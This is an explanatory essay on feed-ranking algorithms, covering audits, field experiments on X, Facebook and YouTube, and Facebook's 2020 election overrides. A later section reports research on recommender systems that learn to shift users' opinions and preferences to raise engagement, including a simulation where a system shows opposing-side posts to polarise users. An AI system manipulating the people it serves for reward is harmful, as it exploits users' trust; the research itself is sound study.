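Even with the data and the trained model, an outsider could reproduce the order of one feed at one moment but could not predict how many people a post would reach. Narayanan warns that when Twitter doubled or quadrupled the scores of paying subscribers' posts, their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. A small rise in the feed might lead a few people to repost a post and so show it to many more, while a post that started very low might remain unseen even with four times the score. Twitter itself could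 have known the average effect only by running an A/B test.

Thickstun told Engadget that as neural networks take over more of the ranking, even the company's own engineers struggle to understand its decisions. The parameters are hard to understand, but engineers can still run experiments on the live system that outsiders cannot. For example, they can change a post's author while keeping its text and see whether the predicted replies change.

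### Audits and data access in the European Union

Outsiders studying a live feed without the operator's help usually recruit real users or create fake accounts. Real users behave naturally but are expensive to recruit and hard to control. Fake accounts are cheap, but they are often scripted to behave in ways no person would.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more ways to examine ranking systems. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the operator tests it. It also lets researchers vetted by regulators request internal data to study risks to society. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that the auditing requirements brought "some hope".

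The annual audits examine whether a platform has met its legal obligations. A favourable audit would not show that the operator understands its system, because an operator could carry out every risk assessment the law requires and still know little about how its ranking affects people.

Researchers with access to Twitter's internal records could have repeated the amplification study with other definitions of reach, or examined individual posts instead of whole parties. Twitter offered outside researchers only aggregated data, on request, because it considered the raw data extremely difficult to share without compromising users' privacy.

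Access to a company's records helps only if the company has collected the right data. Twitter could compare its ranked feed with a chronological one because it had kept 1% of its users on the chronological feed in 2016. If it had put everyone on the ranked feed that year, no researcher or regulator could have made that comparison from its records in 2020.

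## What do experiments on live feeds show that ranking promotes?

Researchers without access to a company's records can study its live feed with help from users. They can ask people to install a browser extension that copies or reorders the feed, or pay them to turn ranking on or off for several weeks. These studies address three separate questions: what ranking shows people, whether they want to see it, and whether it changes them. A feed might show someone many angry posts that she would rather not see, yet not change her opinions.

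### What ranking adds to a feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first 10 posts in each person's ranked feed and the 10 newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

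The table states each difference as a number of standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of chronological posts vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would put the average ranked post above about 59% of chronological posts.

| What participants reported | Ranked posts compared with chronological posts |
|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The author is angry (political posts only) | +0.75 |
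| The post is partisan | +0.24 |
| The post is hostile to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| The post makes me angry | +0.27 |
| The post makes me happy | +0.12 |
| I feel better about the other side | −0.17 |
| I want to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| I want to see posts like this (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues found that ranked posts left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their ranking systems for retention and people should come back to things that make them feel good.

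The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated posts they might normally have scrolled past. But the comparison may understate the long-term effect of ranking, because users who had learned to write for the ranking system would have made the chronological feed angrier too.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison from the summer of 2023, after Twitter had become X. Several hundred American users ran an extension that captured the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Ranking raised the share of posts from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and cut the share from news outlets from 26.7% to 11.3%.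 Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and liberal posts from 32% to 33%.

This tilt towards conservative posts fits Twitter's own audit, which found that ranking usually helped right-wing parties more. The tilt appears to conflict with *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023). Among 51 far-left participants, ranking increased the exposure of far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (margin of error 5% to 43%).

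Both results can be true, because ranking can help conservatives on average while showing individual users more posts from their own side. Gauthier and colleagues found signs of both effects. Conservative posts made up a larger share of political content in the ranked feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, but activists gained most in the feeds of people who shared their politics.

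Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some American Facebook users to chronological feeds around the 2020 election. These users saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have reduced how much political content users saw, whereas X's promoted it. But the studies of Twitter and Facebook both found that ranking favoured hostile or uncivil posts.

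The 69% rise in untrustworthy content would add only about two posts in every hundred, because such posts made up about 3% of what people saw in the ranked Facebook feed.

### Whether users want it

Twitter's internal A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study also wanted ranked posts slightly more (0.06 SD). Ranking may therefore have served people a little better than time order on most topics, but participants wanted the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed (0.18 SD).

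This result makes it harder to argue that people get angry political posts simply because they choose them. The users had already chosen which accounts to follow, and ranking showed them political posts that they said they wanted less than those in a chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by whether she said she wanted to see posts like them. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking by people's stated wishes may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to their opponents. However, the simulation had few posts to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. With a larger supply,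 people might have chosen more civil posts by people they disagree with.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. The study used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then measured which of those posts X's ranking was more likely to promote.

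The researchers used a rank correlation to compare people's values with their feeds. It equals 1 if the values a person considers most important are also the ones that appear most, or that ranking promotes most, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and 0 if there is no relation. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their values. For the values that ranking promoted, it was −0.15. Ranking favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition over posts about caring and dependability.

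The results differed by party, and also by what people did with posts:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain part of the mismatch. For example, a Democrat might see a post that offends her and reply to object. The ranking system responds to her reply by showing her similar posts, which give her more to object to.

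A small number of replies could strongly influence ranking because X gives them so much weight. Replies made up 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study. Under the 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like and 13.5 times as much as a repost. If the predictions matched these frequencies, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points from the three actions if the rest were all likes, and about half if they were all reposts.

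The evidence on replies is thin, however. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so 6.8% would be only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues did not change the weight on replies to see whether the mismatch shrank, and they say future work must test their explanation. The main finding held up better in a second study, where the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

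Some publicity for the study overstated the role of anger. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they agree with. But the table shows that people mostly gave likes and reposts to posts that expressed their own values. Only Democrats' replies fit the claim, and only weakly.

Whether a post matches someone's values is also different from whether they want to see it. Someone who cares little about tradition may enjoy reading about a village festival, and someone who cares deeply about nature may not want to read about forest fires every morning. Milli and colleagues asked people more directly what they wanted, and found a problem mainly with political posts.

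### Whether it changes them

Guess and colleagues tested whether replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one changed people's political attitudes. The experiment ran for three months, from September to December 2020. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

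One outcome was *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility towards the opposing party compared with warmth towards one's own. The experiment was precise enough that an effect much larger than 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely.

The main dispute about this experiment is over the emergency measures Facebook used against misinformation around the election. Measures that worked through ranking would have reduced misinformation in the ranked feed but not in the chronological one. Critics objected that the study could therefore make Facebook's usual ranking look better than it was, especially on untrustworthy content. Because users were randomly assigned, the experiment was still a fair comparison of the two feeds during those months, but it can't show how Facebook's ranking would have performed in an ordinary month. The measures also make the result on attitudes less informative, because if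 Facebook had already removed some of the most inflammatory posts from the ranked feed, turning ranking off would have made less difference to what people saw.

Meta also helped to run the research. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the same project, discloses that Meta paid for work such as recruitment and data collection and collaborated with the academics. Meta's involvement doesn't show that the results were biased, but it makes experiments that researchers run without the operator more valuable.

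Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in 2023. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, which they assigned at random. At the start, 76% had the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
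|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of turning ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of turning it off were. On one of the simpler measures, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

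Gauthier and colleagues think turning ranking on and turning it off have different effects because ranking changes whom people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If this explanation is right, people who turn ranking off keep seeing posts from the accounts it led them to follow. That could help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment.

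The explanation has a gap because Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups that had picked different settings beforehand, rather than turning ranking on and then off again for the same people. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news, and they had opted out of the default. Adjusting for the measured differences did not change the results, but these users may have differed in some other way that made them easier to influence. The findings also apply to X in 2023, when its ranking mostly benefited one side. A system that promoted activists of both parties equally might have pushed people in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

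In a more targeted experiment, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the amount of hostile political content within the ranked feed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They recruited 1,256 American users of X for 10 days in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight features, including partisan hostility, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' normal feeds.

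After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Everyone else kept an unchanged feed. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
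| Move hostile posts down | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Add hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The intervals are wide, and one end of each is close to zero. The two effects are similar in size, but if warmth depended only on the number of hostile posts, adding 23% should have had about a quarter of the effect of removing 91%, or roughly half a degree. Each added post may have had a larger effect because the researchers took the posts from other participants' feeds and placed them where people would see them. The gap between the expected and observed effects could also be due to chance.

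The experiment gives direct evidence that hostile posts can affect how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, though there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment. The sample also excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics.

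The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies changed feeds by different amounts and measured reactions at different times. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's ranking on or off had no effect on affective polarisation, but the switch changed the feed's political mix by only a few percentage points, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts most likely to cause hostility. Milli and colleagues found that ranked posts made people feel worse about the other side, but they asked immediately after each post, so they may have recorded brief annoyance that would not change answers to a survey weeks later.

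### When users' own choices matter more

Critics of YouTube often said that its recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos. To test this, researchers need to separate what YouTube recommends from what viewers choose, since each influences the other. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to do this.

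The researchers used browsing records collected by the media monitoring company Nielsen. Each bot first watched the videos in a real person's history, so that YouTube would learn that person's tastes. The researchers then compared what the person went on to watch with what a bot watched when it followed YouTube's recommendations. If the recommendations were leading people to extreme content, the bot should have watched more of it than the person did.

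For people with extreme tastes, however, YouTube's recommendations led to more moderate videos than those they had chosen themselves, as Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They add that other recent audits of YouTube found no extremist "rabbit holes" and only very mild ideological narrowing, though researchers still dispute whether its recommendations favour one political direction. Milli and colleagues point to other studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from outside YouTube.

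A bot that follows recommendations can't fully substitute for a viewer because it has no feelings about the videos. The researchers also had the bot watch each video in a person's history for only half as long as the person had, which could have limited what YouTube learned from that history. The study measured only what people and bots watched, so it can't show whether the videos changed anyone's views.

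The findings don't transfer directly to X, either. YouTube may have changed its recommendations in response to earlier criticism, and choosing a video takes more deliberate effort than scrolling past a post. On X, turning ranking on also changed whom people followed, so a later audit that treated the accounts people follow purely as their own choice would miss part of ranking's influence.

### Why attitudes may not follow content

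In the ranked Facebook feed of 2020, political posts made up about 14% of the posts people saw. Increasing the number of political posts by 15% would add about two in every hundred posts. People also hear about politics from television, radio, friends and relatives, and a change to their feed affects none of these directly. X's ranking affected people's opinions about current news but not their loyalty to a party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that this may be because party loyalty takes much longer to shift.

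Short experiments can also miss changes that build up slowly. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or less than 0.03 SD a year. Even if social media had caused all of that rise, six weeks at that pace would add only about 0.003 SD, far too little for the 2020 experiments to detect. Such a large role is unlikely, however, because the rise began decades before social media and, between 1996 and 2012, was greatest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

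Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments miss effects that reach both groups. If ranking affects politics mainly by rewarding politicians and journalists for hostility, comparing the groups would show little of that effect.

The size of a change in content is a poor predictor of its effect on people. On X, turning ranking on raised the share of conservative posts by only about three percentage points, yet some opinions shifted. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised exposure to untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, with no detectable change in attitudes. The effect may depend on who writes the posts, whether readers are already inclined to agree, and whether they then follow the author.

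Twitter could have tested whether ranking changes attitudes by surveying users in its chronological holdout and comparing their answers with those of users who had had ranked feeds for years. Users had not chosen their group, so this comparison would have avoided the main weakness of the 2023 experiment. The published audit did not include a survey of users' beliefs.

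## Does a ranking system pursue goals of its own?

In the 2023 experiment on X, people who switched to the ranked feed started following different accounts, which changed what they saw afterwards. This may have been a side effect of showing them new posts, or the ranking system may have learned to cause such changes because they raise the number it maximises. An operator would find the second case harder to correct, because a system that is optimised in a way that rewards an effect tends to find another way to produce it when the first is blocked.

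### The argument from social machines

Cristianini and colleagues argue that some platforms have goals that neither their designers nor their users chose. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent is any system that can choose between actions that affect its surroundings. Animals, organisations and software can all be agents.
2. An agent is autonomous if its internal state and its past interactions determine what it does. A clerk who follows instructions regardless of the outcome is not autonomous in this sense, but a program that picks videos for each viewer is.
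3. An autonomous agent is goal-driven if, on average, it does better than random at bringing about some outcome. That outcome counts as its goal.
4. A machine can have people among its parts. In a *social machine*, software connects the participants and limits what they can do. A feed is one, because it relies on its users' choices to work out what to show next.
5. A social machine can be autonomous and goal-driven as a whole, so it can have a goal that its participants do not share or even know about.

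An online game illustrates the last step. Two strangers see the same picture and score points if they type the same word without communicating. Their best strategy is to type the most likely description, so thousands of people playing for points produce accurate labels for a huge collection of images.

The designers of that game wanted the labels, but Cristianini and colleagues go further and say that a platform's goals emerge from the interaction of all its parts, may differ from what the designers intended, and may drift as new people join. They doubt that a company can steer such a system, because to program a social machine, a designer has to turn the desired overall result into rules and incentives for individuals. Game theorists can do this for auctions, but nobody has a general method that executives could use to create a network without outrageous content.

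The paper is not entirely consistent about where the goals come from. It also describes a recommender system as pursuing an "externally set goal", perhaps traffic and advertising revenue, and choosing only the means. On that reading, the operator set the goal, and what emerged was a set of unintended effects.

### Is doing better than chance enough?

The third step counts too many effects as goals. A ranked feed gets more replies than a random one. It may also spread more angry posts and keep more people up late, and by this standard all three would be goals. Cristianini and colleagues adopt a slogan of the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". But if a purpose is just a net effect, then saying that a platform has purposes its designers did not intend only means that it has effects they did not intend, which is also true of a new road that causes traffic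 jams.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

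0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose a mouse must go left or right to find cheese, which is on the right seven times out of ten. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does as well as a real mouse that has learned where the cheese usually is, and better than the 50% it would get by choosing at random. If someone then moves the cheese so that it is on the left seven times out of ten, a real mouse that learns of the change heads left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while the clockwork mouse's success rate falls to 30%.

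The test also separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, because it cared about position only as a way to get the cheese. An operator could run a similar test by hiding the reply button on angry posts for a random group of users and training a separate model on their data. If that model stopped favouring angry posts, the original model had favoured them as a means of getting replies.

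Whether a ranking system counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on where one draws the system's boundary. They say a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, a trained model whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. Between rounds of training, a ranking model is much like the thermostat, although it does respond to each user's latest actions. The wider process of retraining models, testing them and launching the ones that score best is an agent, because it would adapt to a changed world. But that process includes the operator's staff, and its goal may simply be the launch metric they chose.

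*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on how a researcher draws the causal diagram, even when two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. It proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. This seems better suited to a feed, which might be strongly directed at increasing replies but only weakly at retaining users.

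A system can have a goal and still be controllable. A heating system keeps a room at a set temperature, and anyone can change that temperature by turning a dial. Corrections to a goal-directed system are weakened mainly when they leave its objective unchanged. For example, if an operator demotes quarrels about cycling but keeps rewarding replies, the next model will favour other topics that people quarrel about.

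### How selection can favour changing users

A system that predicts clicks can score better by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. A model that predicts only the next click does not plan to change its users, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains how the process around it can still favour models that do. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when it exists but the learning method behaves as if it did not.

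They tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round. But a program that always defects averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the programs to learn from the current reward alone, and with ordinary training the programs almost always learned to defect, as intended.

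The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored higher and were copied. In large populations cooperation often took over, especially when copying was frequent. The reward was unchanged, and each learner still trained only on the current round. In a feed, cooperating would mean giving up a reply today in a way that makes the user reply more next week.

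Companies' A/B tests also select between versions by results, though Krueger and colleagues did not study them. Suppose version A of a feed gets 100 replies a week from a group of users. Version B gets 95 in the first week, but it draws people into lasting quarrels, so it gets 105, 115 and 125 in the next three. A one-week test favours A by 100 to 95, but a four-week test favours B by 440 to 400, although neither version planned anything. Longer tests can reveal slow harms, but they also make an operator that measures only replies more likely to launch a version that changes people.

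The researchers also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in any topic the system showed them, and came back less often if the top article did not appeal to them, so the readership was bound to change somewhat. When the researchers selected among 20 learners for accuracy, predictions improved sooner, and readers' interests shifted faster and further. Better predictions alone could explain part of that shift. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced extra change only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate learners could not exploit the incentive.

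The proposed fix, *context swapping*, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that other learners benefit from any change it makes. For a feed, this could mean assigning users to a different version every day. Context swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the ordinary level, but it did not work well on the simulated news site. On a real platform, it would also prevent the operator from tracing a slow change in users to one version of the feed.

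### Systems that plan ahead

*Reinforcement learning* makes the incentive explicit. Instead of predicting the next action, the system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to show, that maximises the total reward over a series of recommendations:

Total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward from one recommendation, such as a click or a minute of viewing. The operator sets γ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reaction counts, while at 0.9, a reaction ten recommendations later counts about a third as much as the next one.

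Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, tested a reinforcement learning recommender in live experiments on YouTube. Such recommenders usually learn from records of what an earlier system showed, which can bias what they learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Chen and colleagues with ten items worth from 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best once. A learner that ignores this imbalance ends up showing items in proportion to their value multiplied by their past exposure. It shows the items worth 5 and 6 points about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5%. Chen and colleagues' correction gives more weight to choices the old system rarely made, and the learner then finds the best item.

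*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends this to whole sessions by multiplying the corrections for successive steps. The need for such corrections suggests a limit on what a system can learn from records. If a plan for changing a user takes ten particular recommendations in a row, and the old system would have made each one 5% of the time, only about one session in 10 trillion would contain the whole sequence. A model might still learn the plan from similar sessions, but it seems unlikely to learn an elaborate strategy unless the old system already behaved in a similar way.

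Simulations remove this limit, because the system can try anything on artificial users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define *user tampering* as influencing people's opinions to gain more engagement later. They call tampering *learnable* if changing a user's opinions would raise the system's reward. A system *exploits* tampering if it recommends something it would not have recommended in a world where recommendations didn't change opinions.

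One simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones. Seeing posts from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

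Suppose each right-wing post raises this user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value. Showing only left-wing posts yields an average of 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones yield:

7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95

With these numbers, the detour produces more clicks overall only if the system plans over more than 13 recommendations. For a system that optimises only for the next click, showing the right-wing posts is never the better choice.

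The simulated system learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of each series to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the other side, and after that it mostly showed posts the user now liked more. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users but left the centrist alone, since shifting that user's preferences would have gained it nothing.

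Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a system can discover such an effect where it exists, but not that it exists in real feeds. They also tried a simple alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the series and then kept to the most successful source, and it earned similar rewards. The random phase would have polarised users a little by accident, but the comparison still suggests that an operator might lose little reward by choosing a safer method.

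Carroll, Dragan and colleagues looked for a way to detect the problem before launch in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulation, users' tastes could shift in ways that made their choices less random and so made the users easier to satisfy. The table compares a system that considers only the next choice with two that plan ahead. The last two columns show how well the recommended items would have suited users if their tastes had stayed the same, or had developed under random recommendations.

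| System | Engagement | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would not have liked. The penalty reversed this, partly because it directly rewarded the measures in the last two columns. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight. With the penalty, engagement was 8% lower than under the system that did not plan, but 30% lower than under the planning system without a penalty. A company already using that planning system would be unlikely to consider a 30% loss slight.

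Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on records of users' choices to forecast how a new system would change their tastes. The model ranked the systems they compared correctly, but it could greatly overrate the harmful, unpenalised one. In one test it gave that system a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An operator could use such a forecast to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either was safe. The simulated users were also much simpler than people, and the researchers had deliberately given the system an incentive to change them.

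### What deployed systems have shown

Operators have since tested planning on real users. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement learning system with one that considered only the next recommendation, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The planning system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and "long watches" by 15.81%. The paper presents this as a gain in satisfaction, although it counted any view of 10 seconds or more as a long watch.

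The gains over longer periods are much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learned to build lasting relationships between viewers and authors. The Chinese video company Kuaishou tested it on 20% of its short-video users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a gain of this size with millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of even a billion users is only 210,000.

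An operator can also look further ahead without replacing its model. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a method that works with different kinds of model and credits recommendations with later engagement. Pinterest tested it on 1.5% of its home feed traffic for three to four weeks and reported statistically significant gains. Whether an operator has an incentive to change its users therefore depends more on how far ahead it counts their reactions than on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

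All three tests measured what people did on the platform, so a rise in later engagement has at least two possible explanations: the system may have changed people's tastes, or it may have learned not to show them six similar videos in a row. Researchers can't use the definition of tampering to tell which is right, because nobody can train a second system in a world where recommendations leave real people unchanged.

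### Do feeds make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that feeds make their users more predictable, because a system that maximises clicks gets more of them from people whose behaviour it can predict. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite his 2019 book *Human Compatible* for the underlying worry that a system using reinforcement learning could choose recommendations for their long-term influence on a person's interests and beliefs. Russell also co-wrote the preference-shift simulation.

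The reasoning about incentives is sound, except that predictability helps a system that maximises clicks only when it leads to more clicks. Suppose one reader clicks on half the football posts and half the political posts she sees, while another clicks on 10% of football posts and 90% of political ones. With an equal mix of posts, both click half the time. The system can get a 90% click rate from the second reader by showing her only politics, but changing the mix does not raise the first reader's rate. Someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable, yet the system gets no clicks from her. A system rewarded for accurate predictions, like Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, would do very well with such a person.

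The simulations suggest that a ranking system may learn to make people more predictable if its recommendations can have that effect and either the system counts rewards far enough ahead or the operator selects versions by their long-term results. It is much less clear whether recommendations in real feeds can make people more predictable. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The experiment on X that found changes in opinions did not test whether people became easier to predict.

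Better predictions over time would not prove Russell right, because they could improve without the feed changing anybody. The platform gathers more data about each user, and people whose tastes it predicts badly may leave, which would raise its average accuracy. A fair test would randomly assign people to ranked or chronological feeds for several years, then show both groups the same random selection of posts. The operator would train a separate model on each group's reactions, using equal amounts of data. It would include people who had stopped using the app if it could persuade them to return. If the model for the ranked group were consistently more accurate, the ranked feed would probably have made those people more predictable.

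## Which ways of steering a feed work, and what do they cost?

An operator can change what a feed shows without knowing whether the feed changes people. The simplest methods override the ranking system's output and leave its objective unchanged. Others add new signals to the score, change what counts as a good post, or give users some control.

### Overriding the ranking

TikTok's staff can push a video into people's For You feeds until it reaches a chosen number of views. The company calls this "heating", according to leaked documents cited in a comparison of feed algorithms published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Heating gets a video seen whatever the model predicts, but each heated view displaces another video, and viewers may not like the heated one.

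Facebook used overrides on a far larger scale around the 2020 US election. It called them "break the glass" measures, and 63 of them affected News Feed. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) discusses 12 measures that appear in a leaked memo. Jackson helped write the memo for the congressional committee investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

One of the 12 was *proportional demotion*. Facebook's software estimated how likely a post was to contain hate speech or incite violence, then cut the post's distribution by the same percentage. Internal messages suggest this worked very well, but Facebook had to act on low estimates to reach most of the harmful posts. Suppose 1,000 posts each get an estimate of 30%, and the estimates are right on average. All 1,000 lose 30% of their distribution, so the 300 that break the rules still keep 70% of theirs,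 and 700 innocent posts are demoted too. Executives hesitated to accept this, then gradually gave way.

Facebook also gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers, which normally played a minor part in ranking. Roose and colleagues report that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

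Estimates of the overall effect are rough. *Internal Alarm, Public Shrugs* (Mac and Frenkel, 2021) quotes an employee's guess that about 30 measures had at least halved the share of content that broke the rules. Courthouse News reports that outside researchers estimated that views of misinformation fell by at least 24%. The researchers could not withhold the measures from a random group of users, so changes in the news may have affected their estimate.

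A field experiment from the same election gives firmer evidence. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that, among users who had agreed to take part, the intervention cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. Over several months, it had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. This suggests that operators can change exposure much more easily than beliefs.

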